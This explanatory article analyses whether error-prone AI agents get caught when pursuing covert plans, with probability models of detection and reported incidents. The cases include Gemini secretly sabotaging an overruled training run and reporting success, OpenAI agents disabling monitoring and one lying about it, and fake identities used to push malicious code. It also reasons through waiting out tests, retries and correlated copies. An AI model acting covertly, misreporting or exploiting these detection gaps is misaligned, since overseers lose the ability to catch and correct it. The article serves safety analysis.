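# Why unreliable AI agents tend to be caught when they act covertly, and how long that lasts

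## What is the claimed asymmetry between hiding a plan and detecting it?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and acts over many steps with little human input. Given a programming job, it reads the code, edits files, runs tests and reports back, sometimes after hours of work. AI safety researchers worry that such an agent might pursue a goal its operators never authorised and hide this from them. One reply is that current agents make too many mistakes to succeed, because a hidden plan must go right at every step, while the people watching need to notice only one thing wrong. The AI company Anthropic has used versions of this argument in its published risk assessments since 2025, and people in computer security made a form of it long before.

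*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated case in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent at a fictional AI laboratory. The team had scheduled an overnight training run to remove certain concepts from a model, including some related to introspection. The agent had objected twice, and the project lead had closed the question. The agent then secretly altered the job so that it ran normally but removed nothing, and in the morning it reported success. It admitted the change only when the lead questioned it directly before release.

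Anyone who looked closely at any one of several clues could have discovered the scheme sooner and stopped the release. The agent had written in its reasoning that the key was "to intervene subtly". Its altered file was on the disk. The diagnostic readings were nearly flat, which is odd for a run that supposedly worked. A few pointed questions eventually stopped the release.

The case does not show how often this happens. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the run in 11 of 20 trials, but the other eleven models combined acted covertly in one of 220. The researchers had also searched for a scenario that would bring out such behaviour, and in 12 of its 20 trials Gemini's output expressed suspicion that it was in a test.

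### Terms

A step is one action in a job, such as a command, an edit or a message. A covert plan is a series of steps towards a goal the operators did not authorise, taken while keeping them from noticing. The literature usually calls this scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of the developer or user. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) also requires the pursuit to be strategic, which it explains as carrying out complex plans of many steps. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) requires only that misalignment and covertness occur together, so a single concealed act qualifies. The difference matters here because the argument from unreliability is much weaker for a single act than for a long plan.

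A slip is an error that leaves a sign of the covert plan that an observer could notice. Gemini's written remark about subtlety was a slip, but the flat readings were not, because the sabotage would have produced them even if carried out flawlessly.

A monitor is a person, program or AI model that reviews what an agent does, writes or reasons. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using one language model to read the working notes that another writes before it acts. OpenAI found that models often stated their intentions outright in these notes, even writing "Let's hack", but that penalising such thoughts during training left most of the misbehaviour in place and led the models to hide their intent. Catching models this way therefore depends partly on developers not penalising what the notes contain.

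### The argument

With these terms the argument takes four premises.

1. A covert plan that could do serious harm has many steps, and each of them must both work and stay hidden.
2. Present agents err at an appreciable rate per step.
3. Some of those errors are slips.
4. One slip that somebody notices is enough to stop the plan.

So an unreliable agent that attempts such a plan will usually get caught, because even a small risk at each step adds up over a long job.

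Anthropic (2025) gave perhaps the clearest statement of this in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, then a recent model. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, such as adding two- or three-digit numbers incorrectly, calling functions that do not exist, and trying to collect payment at account numbers it had made up. If such a model tried anything as hard as sabotage, the company reasoned, it would "fail visibly often enough" for staff to notice the tendency. This argument applies to a heavily used model that would make many attempts, and it gives less assurance that any single attempt would be caught.

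Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 used the same reasoning for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model still got dates wrong, ignored available tools and accidentally deleted files. Anthropic took these errors as indirect evidence that the model could not have concealed a goal across large numbers of monitored interactions. Anthropic also judged that causing a catastrophe through a few acts of sabotage would take "a series of subtle and hard steps", which is the first premise of the argument.

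An agent's errors expose a covert plan only if they point towards it. If the agent miscalculates halfway through, the plan may simply break, and a reviewer will see an ordinary bug. Anthropic offered some evidence that errors do point towards the plan. It had not seen Opus 4 or similar models attempt complex sabotage without leaving clear signs in their reasoning, their choice of actions or the system logs. This observation is worth less for real use, where nobody can count the covert acts that left no sign, than for simulated tests, where the researchers know what they set up.

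Developers may also see signs of a dangerous plan without recognising them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, doubts that these signs would look any different from the misbehaviour developers already see and tolerate. A reviewer who watches agents cut corners every day may well mistake the one important sign for routine corner-cutting.

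METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reviewed the case for Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but judged several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### The intruder's dilemma

The argument reverses the familiar security saying that defenders must succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (May 2009), Richard Bejtlich, who taught and wrote about detecting intrusions, argued that the intruder has the harder job once inside, because the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators" of the intruder's presence to begin a response. Even one compromised computer produces a variety of these indicators, and the chance of discovery rises as the intrusion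 spreads to more machines.

Bejtlich said that detection depends on how much the defender can see, and that security teams often have little say in this because they do not own the computers. A month later, in *Incident Detection Paradigms*, he added that intruders generally cannot hide "perfectly, continuously, perpetually", but that brief intrusions which take little data are harder to spot. He thought this had an upside for defenders, since hurried intruders steal less. He also insisted that an indicator is only the start of analysis, and that someone still has to gather enough evidence to confirm it.

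The two sayings apply to different stages of an attack. The attacker has the advantage while breaking in, when one weakness is enough, but the defender has it afterwards, because each further day and each further machine is another chance of discovery. An AI agent starts at the later stage because its operators have given it access to do its job, so a long, covert plan faces the intruder's dilemma. If a single action within the agent's permissions would do the damage, though, the attacker's saying applies again. Anthropic made the same distinction for Opus 4, where its evidence gave strong reassurance about harm that needs long, reliable and hidden work, and less about harm from one-off actions.

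An AI company can in principle see far more than Bejtlich's security teams could, because it controls the machines its agents work on and can record every command and much of the written reasoning. In practice, monitoring has had gaps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI has seen several cases in which an agent, while still monitored itself, launched a new workload with monitoring switched off. Mowshowitz points to an Anthropic evaluation in which agents had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large review of old records, which it began after events at OpenAI. Bejtlich recommended this kind of second look at stored evidence, which finds what the first look missed, but only after the intruder has had plenty of time to act.

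### Failing, being caught and being caught in time

People who rely on the argument tend to conflate three claims: that covert plans usually fail, that they are usually caught, and that they are caught before they do harm.

The claim that a covert plan will fail requires the fewest assumptions. If the plan has many steps and the model makes frequent errors, it is likely to fail whether or not anyone is watching. But if it fails silently, the operators learn nothing, and the same model can try again the next day.

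A covert agent is caught only if it leaves a sign and someone notices it. In July 2026 an agent in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, using invented identities to vouch for it. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) reports that a human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. The episode lasted 34.5 hours and caused no harm. It fits the claimed asymmetry, since one attentive reader stopped an elaborate deception. However, the institute thought the deception was a by-product of the agent doing its task, not something it had set out to do, and the model was running without the restrictions of the commercial product.

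The claim that matters for safety is that agents are caught in time, and it is the hardest to establish. Somebody has to notice the sign, understand it and act before the damage is done. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that these steps don't always happen together. In early October, two of its coding agents weakened internal monitoring during routine work. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company as saying that they had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards. One agent then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI found both cases and published them on October 20, but Help Net Security notes that nothing had automatically stopped either run. It is unclear whether the agents were scheming, and OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation.

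An incident in July went wrong at a different point. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had been using an improvised message board to share ways to reach the internet, and their activity brought down an internal server. By OpenAI's account, the security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and let the evaluations resume. The team noticed the warning sign and treated it as a security matter, but people did not recognize its wider meaning at the time.

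Whether detection can prevent harm also depends largely on when in the plan the harm occurs. In the simulated laboratory, the faulty model existed from the early hours, but the damage would have come with its release, so a question in the morning was early enough to prevent it. The coding agents described in *Scheming in the wild* bypassed safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones. Because the harm was done as soon as they acted, catching them later could only help people understand the loss.

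### Accidents or sabotage

This asymmetry bears on whether accidents are, for now, a larger danger than deliberate misbehaviour. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) approached that question by splitting the errors a model makes when it repeats a task into bias, which consistently leans one way, and variance, which scatters from run to run. A model steadily pursuing a wrong goal would show mostly bias. The share of error due to variance changed with model size in different ways across experiments, and the researchers concluded that size alone is unlikely to eliminate variance. They think this suggests a future in which AI systems sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

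Unreliability is an awkward source of comfort, because mistakes that expose an agent, such as Opus 4.6's accidental deletions, can also do harm. In February 2026, Anthropic listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings among the possible causes of harm. Two months later, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, left "honest mistakes" out of its threat model. Mowshowitz objects to the same exclusion in the August report, arguing that most of the harm in OpenAI's summer incidents was incidental.

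The April document also shows how heavily Anthropic had come to rely on this argument. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might be able to carry out every task its risk scenarios required, given enough computing time, no monitoring and the freedom to fail and try again, so it generally stopped arguing that the model lacked the skill. The limits on ability it still relied on were that the model was poor at acting covertly and could not do so reliably.

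## How do small risks at each step add up?

Anthropic's reassurance about Opus 4 depended on how much the model would have had to hide. If each covert step carries a 1% chance of exposure, an agent that takes several hundred steps is almost certain to be discovered. The odds change considerably if the agent can fail without being noticed, try again, wait, or run as many copies at once.

Let e be the slip rate, the chance that the agent makes a slip at any one step, and q the catch probability, the chance that somebody notices a slip, understands it and acts in time. Multiplying them gives the exposure rate, h = e × q, which is the chance per step that the watchers catch the plan. If an agent slips at 2% of its steps and the watchers catch half of its slips, h is 1%. If they catch only one slip in twenty, h is 0.1%. This formula holds only when slips are the only thing that can expose the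 plan. Gemini's sabotage left flat readings no matter how well the agent carried it out, so its h was higher than e × q.

### Staying hidden for n steps

If an agent has the same probability h of being exposed at each step, independent of the other steps, it gets through n steps unexposed with probability (1 − h)^n.

| Exposure rate per step (h) | Still hidden after 100 steps | Still hidden after 1,000 steps | Steps until the odds are even |
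|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because, for small h, the result depends almost entirely on h × n, the expected number of exposures over the whole plan. When that number is one, the chance of no exposure is about 37%. If h falls tenfold, the agent can therefore take about ten times as many steps at the same odds. This is true whether h fell because the agent slips a tenth as often or because the watchers catch a tenth as many of its slips.

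Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) makes the same point about failures in general, using the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. If the hazard rate at every moment is divided by the same factor, the length of task an agent can manage at any given level of reliability grows by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve.

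According to the same essay, if the hazard rate is constant, the task an agent completes 99% of the time is only about a seventieth as long as the one it completes half the time, and each further nine of reliability divides the length by ten. A covert plan with h at 0.1% has a 50% chance of staying hidden for 693 steps, but a 99% chance for only ten. At that rate, an agent that would act only when almost sure of going unnoticed could take very few steps. Under this arithmetic, that is the best case for the watchers.

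Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the constant-rate formula only as a baseline for ordinary errors, then gives a more general formula that multiplies the chances of getting through each step given that nothing has gone wrong before. The general formula is always true, but using it requires knowing how the risk changes during the plan. The risk might rise, because a reviewer who has seen one odd thing looks harder at the next. It might also be lower than it seemed, since an agent that has gone fifty steps unnoticed may be working where nobody looks.

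Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, note that without any assumption about dependence, the guaranteed reliability of a chain of m parts drops to zero once the average part is less reliable than 1 − 1/m. A hundred steps with a 1% risk each are exactly at that threshold. The share of plans that stay hidden could then be anywhere from zero, if no plan is exposed at more than one step, to 99%, if the exposures all fall in the same 1% of plans. The 37% in the table lies between these extremes because it assumes the steps are independent.

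The assumption can fail simply because monitoring is uneven. Suppose covert work has a 2% chance of being exposed at each step on half of an agent's jobs, and the other half are never monitored. The average is still 1% per step, but 57% of 100-step plans now stay hidden, because every plan on the unmonitored jobs survives. If each plan instead has 50 monitored steps and 50 unmonitored ones, the share that stays hidden falls back to about 36%. An average exposure rate can therefore be badly misleading when monitoring differs between jobs, but hardly misleads when monitoring differs only between steps of the same job.

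### Failing without anyone noticing

A plan can also end because the agent gets something wrong and nobody sees anything suspicious. Let f be the chance per step of such a silent failure. The plan then succeeds with probability (1 − f − h)^n. At every step the two bad endings have the same relative odds, f to h, so the watchers catch a share h/(f + h) of the plans that do not succeed, and the rest fail silently. For a plan of 50 steps:

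| Silent failure per step (f) | Exposure per step (h) | Succeed | Caught | Fail silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 55% | 38% | 8% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 86% | 5% | 9% |

The agent in the top row is clumsy and usually fails, but the watchers learn of only one failure in three. The agent in the middle row is much better at its work but no better at hiding. The watchers catch it more often because its plans last long enough for it to slip up. The agent in the bottom row is also better at hiding, and the watchers almost never catch it.

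Successful covert plans rose throughout, but a developer who counted only catches would see 26 per hundred attempts, then 38, then 5, and might conclude that the problem had got worse and then gone away. So the number of catches is a poor guide to the danger unless the developer also has some idea of how many attempts went undetected.

Catches rise in the middle row because silent failures became rarer before slips did. If both had fallen tenfold together, catches would have dropped from 26% to 5% without rising first. There is some reason to expect silent failures to fall first, since developers train agents hard to finish their tasks. A more competent agent makes fewer of the errors that break a plan, but it won't necessarily learn to stop giving itself away.

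An agent that fails silently can also try again, which the table doesn't account for. Suppose it repeats the plan until it succeeds or the watchers catch it, and each attempt is independent. The watchers then catch the clumsy agent 54% of the time, the more competent one 41% of the time, and the one that also hides well 5% of the time. By this measure, even the first gain in competence helps the agent.

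### When a failed step is not the end

So far we have assumed that every step must succeed because one error ends the plan. Real agents read the error message and try again, which weakens that assumption.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, calculated how retries affect a robot's chance of success. If each attempt at a step independently succeeds with probability p, and the robot always knows whether it worked, the chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 80%, allowing a second attempt raises the chance to 96%, and a third raises it to 99.2%. Each further attempt adds less, but the gains compound over a long task. The chance of completing 50 steps in a row rises from about 1 in 70,000 with single attempts to 67% with up to three attempts per step.

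A covert agent risks exposure at every attempt, though. Let that risk be 1%, whether or not the attempt works. Each attempt then ends in unseen success 79.2% of the time, in unseen failure 19.8% of the time, and in exposure 1% of the time. With up to three attempts, a single step works unseen with probability 0.792 × (1 + 0.198 + 0.198²), or 98.0%. The watchers catch the agent at that step 1.2% of the time, and it runs out of attempts 0.8% of the time. Over 50 steps these small differences become large ones:

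| Attempts allowed per step | Succeed | Caught | Fail silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | about 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 95% |
| Up to three | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| No limit | 53% | 47% | none |

An agent that cannot retry almost always fails before anyone could notice it. With three attempts, it is most often caught, and with unlimited attempts, only detection can stop the plan. Detection is therefore the main obstacle for an agent that can recover from errors, and its error rate on single steps does little to predict whether a covert plan would fail without being detected.

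Each retry adds another chance of the agent being caught. A successful 50-step plan with up to three attempts at each step takes about 61 attempts. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of exposure, the chance of staying hidden throughout is about 54%. Multiplying this by the 67% chance of getting every step to work gives the 36% in the table. Wang, Wen and colleagues observe that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. At a 1% risk per operation, that would cut the chance of staying hidden from 82% to 45%.

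The agent also has to know when a step has failed. In the robot formula, suppose it judges its own results correctly only 90% of the time, so that it sometimes moves on from a failure and sometimes repeats a step that had worked. The chance of finishing 50 steps with up to three attempts each then falls from 67% to about 10%, even with no risk of exposure. Software makes failures easier to detect because commands and tests report errors. But a covert agent also needs to know whether it is still hidden, and it may get no sign that a reviewer has noticed something.

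Retries are also less independent than the formula requires. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents got a step wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% after a right one. *SkillHorizon* (2026) found that allowing seven further checks instead of three raised recovery only from 84.4% to 87.9% on its shorter workloads. Many failures evidently come from something the agent cannot do, and retrying does not fix those. If one step in a hundred is impossible for the agent, 39% of 50-step plans contain at least one such step, and retrying it only increases the risk of being caught.

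An agent can also go back and repair an earlier mistake. In an illustrative calculation by Wang, Wen and colleagues, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. With no correction, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of correcting an outstanding error at each step, about 60% survive. In a covert plan, an uncorrected slip would also stay visible until the agent dealt with it, so quick correction would lower both f and h.

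The agent must still get each step to work eventually, before anyone catches it, so a weaker form of the premise holds. If the agent recovers well, nearly all the safety in the argument has to come from h.

### Short plans and plans that wait

Since the odds depend on h × n, an agent can improve them as much by taking fewer steps as by making fewer errors. If the clumsy agent, with 2% silent failure and 1% exposure per step, needs only five steps instead of fifty, it succeeds 86% of the time and the watchers catch it 5% of the time. The agent that was ten times more reliable on both counts had the same odds over fifty steps.

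This is why Anthropic's report on Opus 4 gave less assurance about one-off actions. Whether a short plan could do serious harm depends on the agent's permissions and surroundings, and can't be determined by measuring its error rate. A single drastic action may also be more conspicuous than each of fifty small ones, in which case the risk of detection per step is higher for plans with fewer steps.

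The risk of exposure can grow over time even if the agent does nothing more. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) applied similar arithmetic to people. He gave each conspirator a small yearly chance of revealing the secret, by accident or on purpose, estimated from three exposed scandals. His lowest estimate, from the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, was about four in a million per person per year. Even at that rate, with up to 30,000 people knowing the secret, exposure is as likely as not within six years.

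These estimates are rough. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. He could also only use secrets that did come out, so the best-kept ones are missing. He tried to compensate by overstating the number of people involved, which lowers the estimated risk per person.

Grimes's distinction between conspiracies that need constant upkeep and single events that need no further action is more useful here. In his original paper, the chance that a single event had come to light rose for some decades and then fell as the participants died. His *Correction* (2016) fixed the formula, after which the chance can only rise with time, though more slowly as participants die. For an AI agent, stored records are the closest thing to surviving witnesses, and a company can keep them for as long as it likes. An agent that has already done something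 covert therefore gains nothing by waiting unless the records disappear.

An agent that waits before acting covertly, and does its assigned work honestly until then, leaves nothing to find from that period, so only the steps after the wait count towards n. In the simplest case, its risk of being caught while it waits is close to zero.

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) show how small risks add up during testing. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it sees no deliberate vulnerability, uses the assistant 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant that misbehaves at a fixed rate of 1% has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing. One that chooses its own rate, but cannot tell tests from real use, does best by misbehaving about once per 1,000 tasks. At that rate it would average one vulnerability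 over the 1,000 tests, so it has a 37% chance of inserting none and passing. If it passes, it goes on to insert about ten vulnerabilities in real use. Testing still helps, because it often catches the assistant and limits the damage when it does not.

If real use is likely to contain some unmistakable sign that testing is over, the assistant's best strategy may be to behave perfectly until it sees one. Tests then reveal nothing about its intentions, however many are run. The formula (1 − h)^n still holds, but h, the risk at each step, is zero during testing.

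In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 could sabotage rarely enough to get past occasional checks but often enough to do so at least once. The model did extremely poorly in the conditions most like ordinary intermittent monitoring, and was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored work were obviously different. That result is out of date for current models. In September 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks.

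When an agent is patient, its developers also miss the warning that an early failure would have given them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional AI that does some subtle sabotage but never attempts a takeover, because no opportunity seems worth the risk of getting caught. Its developers never learn that it is misaligned, and a more capable successor eventually takes over.

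But waiting also carries a risk that builds up over time. Developers retrain and replace models often, and a new model may not keep the goal that the old one was waiting to pursue. If the chance of replacement were 10% a month, an agent that had to wait a year to act would have a 28% chance of still being in place. How far this would push an agent to act early depends on whether its successors would share its goal, which this calculation leaves out.

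### Many copies

Developers run many copies of the same model, which should make covert action easier to detect. Suppose each covert attempt has only a 5% chance of being caught, roughly the same as for the most reliable agent above. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Anthropic relied on this kind of reasoning when it expected that repeated sabotage by Opus 4 would be discovered.

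The figure holds only if each copy's chance of being caught is independent of the others'. A 5% catch rate could mean that each copy separately runs a 5% risk. It could also mean that the model is always caught in one situation out of twenty and never in the rest. In that case, if all 100 copies are in the same situation, the chance of catching at least one is 5%, the same as for a single copy.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, give an example with two judgements, each wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one judgement is wrong 36% of the time, and if they are fully shared, only 20%. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) provides a convenient model for cases in between, in which all copies do the same thing with probability ρ and otherwise act independently. For the 100 attempts, this model gives a 52% chance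 of at least one catch when ρ is 0.5 and a 14% chance when ρ is 0.9.

Measured values for ordinary errors can be that high. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at about 0.91. By the standard formula for averaging, m copies with correlation ρ carry as much information as m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones, so 30 copies carried about as much as 1.1 independent copies. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for agents that share a base model, however many copies are added. These results measure how well averaging removes error, so they don't directly give the chance of catching at least one copy, but they show how little repeated runs may vary.

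Agents doing tasks show a similar pattern. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If catches overlapped that much and each copy had a 5% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one of two copies was caught would be 5.3%, compared with 9.75% if the copies were independent. Pairing two different models reduced the overlap, but choosing them from different companies didn't clearly reduce it further.

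The problem may also grow as models improve. Beaumaster and Schrater had three copies of a model judge the same teammate in a game. A single copy was wrong 32% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, while all three were wrong 16% and 9% of the time. So when a given copy was wrong, all three were wrong about half the time for the weaker model and about four times in five for the stronger one. If slips follow the same pattern, a more reliable model would slip less often and its copies would be more likely to slip in the same situations. Both changes make it less likely that at least one slip is caught.

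None of these experiments measured slips in covert plans, and most gave the copies identical questions. In the numerical estimates, the errors in repeated answers were almost uncorrelated once the error common to each question was removed. Copies working on many different jobs would therefore be less alike than copies doing the same one. The true figure for a developer with varied work is probably well above 5%, but nobody has shown how far below 99.4% it is.

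When copies of an agent behave alike, the first catch is less likely, but the developer learns more from it because the lesson probably applies to the other copies. Anthropic expected that if Opus 4 repeatedly failed along any one route to sabotage, the company could add safeguards against that route.

An agent can do harm even if it is almost certain to be caught at some point. In 100 independent attempts, the agent with the 5% catch rate would succeed about 86 times, fail unnoticed about 9 times and be caught about 5 times. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that even a very small failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests, but would happen about 100 times in a million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to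 predict misaligned actions that are absent from an evaluation but appear once a system is widely used.

How much harm the first catch prevents depends on when the copies run. If all 100 start together and advance at the same pace, there is a 50% chance that at least one has been caught by about the seventh of their fifty steps, and a developer who then immediately stopped every copy would prevent nearly all the harm. If the attempts run one after another, an average of 18 or 19 succeed before the first catch, compared with fewer than one for the clumsy agent.

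## Do real agents' errors accumulate in this way?

The formula (1 − h)^n assumes that an agent runs the same risk at every step. Nobody has enough records of covert plans to test this directly, but we have plenty of evidence, mostly from METR, about how agents fail at ordinary work. In 2025, a constant risk seemed to fit that evidence well. A reanalysis in early 2026 suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on, which greatly changes the odds for an agent that needs to be almost certain of success.

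### How METR measures agents

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and estimated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. This length, called the agent's 50% time horizon, measures difficulty by how long people take, not how long the agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

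*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the current version, which has 228 tasks. Several software engineers attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, it used an expert's estimate. A program marks each attempt by an agent as a pass or a fail. METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of human time, and finds the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

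These results show whether a run passed, but not when it went wrong, so any claim that an agent's risk changes during a task rests on comparing shorter tasks with longer ones. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, and the data cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

### A half-life, and then a correction

Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* is the source of the hazard-rate arithmetic in the previous section. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two. An agent would then have a half-life, so if it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Ord suggested that this is because a long task consists of many subtasks and failing any of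 them ruins the whole, which is also the reasoning behind (1 − h)^n.

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR measured horizons of 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. A constant hazard fitted the human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so under a constant hazard their success rate would have been below 1% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

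In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest model in the statistics of survival. It gives the chance of getting through a task of length t as

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes over time. When k is 1, the hazard is constant. When k is above 1, it rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. When k is below 1, it falls, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model and for people, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

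Ord accepted the correction within weeks because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since, as he observes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a curve with an extra parameter will always fit better. He reads the AI values of k as clustering around 0.6. At that value, the hazard ten hours into a task is about 40% of the hazard after one hour. At the human value, it is about 23%.

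Newer models have a lower hazard throughout, but the shape of the curve has hardly changed. Hamilton found no correlation between k and model size, though he warns that the estimates for weaker models are based on little data. METR's original trend also suggests a stable shape, because the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days, respectively, and a change in shape would have made those doubling times diverge.

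A falling hazard also changes how errors relate to horizons. Ord's rule, that dividing the hazard by some factor multiplies every horizon by the same factor, is exact only when the hazard is constant. With k at 0.6, halving the hazard at every moment makes every horizon about 3.2 times as long, and cutting it by about a third doubles them.

### Does the risk really fall during a task?

Hamilton suggests that people fail less as they go on because they are better at correcting their errors. An agent that has understood a task well enough to get through the early stages might also have less left to get wrong. But Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that the same pattern could appear even if the risk of failure never fell during a task.

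Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 5 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 80 hours. The risk of failure per hour is constant within each kind. By the twentieth hour, the agent has failed at nearly all the hard tasks, so most of the remaining tasks are easy and the average risk per hour is about a quarter of what it was at the start. In the previous section, the average risk of exposure fell over time for the same reason, because most of the surviving plans were in jobs without monitoring.

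METR has some evidence that tasks differ in this way. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the results of GPT-5, released in August 2025, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved that last group half the time on average, about two thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved.

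So the 50% success rate describes the set of tasks better than it describes any single task. An agent that attempts a covert plan as long as its horizon may be almost sure to succeed or have no chance, depending on what the plan involves. Nguyen and Fithian likewise allow repeated runs by one agent on one task to be more alike than the agent's ability and the task's difficulty would explain.

Hägele and colleagues split errors into a consistent part and a scattered part. In the GPT-5 figures, many failures near the horizon appear to be consistent, meaning they happen every time. An agent that lacks a necessary skill will also fail every time, so these failures are not evidence of a consistent wrong goal. The groups are also approximate, because METR runs each task only six times. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing all six runs.

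### Why the shape matters for concealment

The table compares three shapes for an agent whose 50% horizon is 20 hours.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task completed 99% of the time | 17 minutes | 1 minute | under 1 second |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 97% | 89% | 80% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

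The "under 1 second" figure is too unreliable to take literally, because a curve can be badly wrong at its ends when nearly all the data lie in the middle. The result for AI agents is also sensitive to k. At k = 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, the 99% horizon is 11 minutes and the success rate at 80 hours is 9%.

If slips followed these curves, a falling hazard would help the watchers against a cautious agent but hurt them against a reckless one. An agent that acts only when 99% sure of staying hidden could do about one minute of covert work, compared with 17 minutes under a constant hazard. An agent that risks an 80-hour plan would stay hidden three times as often as it would under a constant hazard.

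The choice of curve matters at least as much as the value of k. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one and found that each fit seven of the 14 models better. The two curves nearly coincide for success rates between 20% and 80%, but at 99%, according to Ord, the Weibull horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic one. For the 20-hour agent, the Weibull horizon is one minute and the logistic horizon is about 20. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible to him before he looked at any data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Concealment depends on the high-reliability end of the curve, because an agent with much to lose from being caught needs to be very reliable.

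A covert plan's chance of success can also depend on whether it is one long job or many short ones. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because nothing connects them. Suppose the 20-hour agent must carry out 50 ten-minute covert acts. Under a constant hazard, it has a 75% chance of succeeding at all of them, whether they form a single job of eight hours and 20 minutes or 50 unrelated ones. With k at 0.6, its chance is 66% for the single job but only 14% for the 50 separate acts, because it goes through the risky opening stage 50 times. A plan made up of small deceptions across many conversations may therefore be much harder than its total length suggests.

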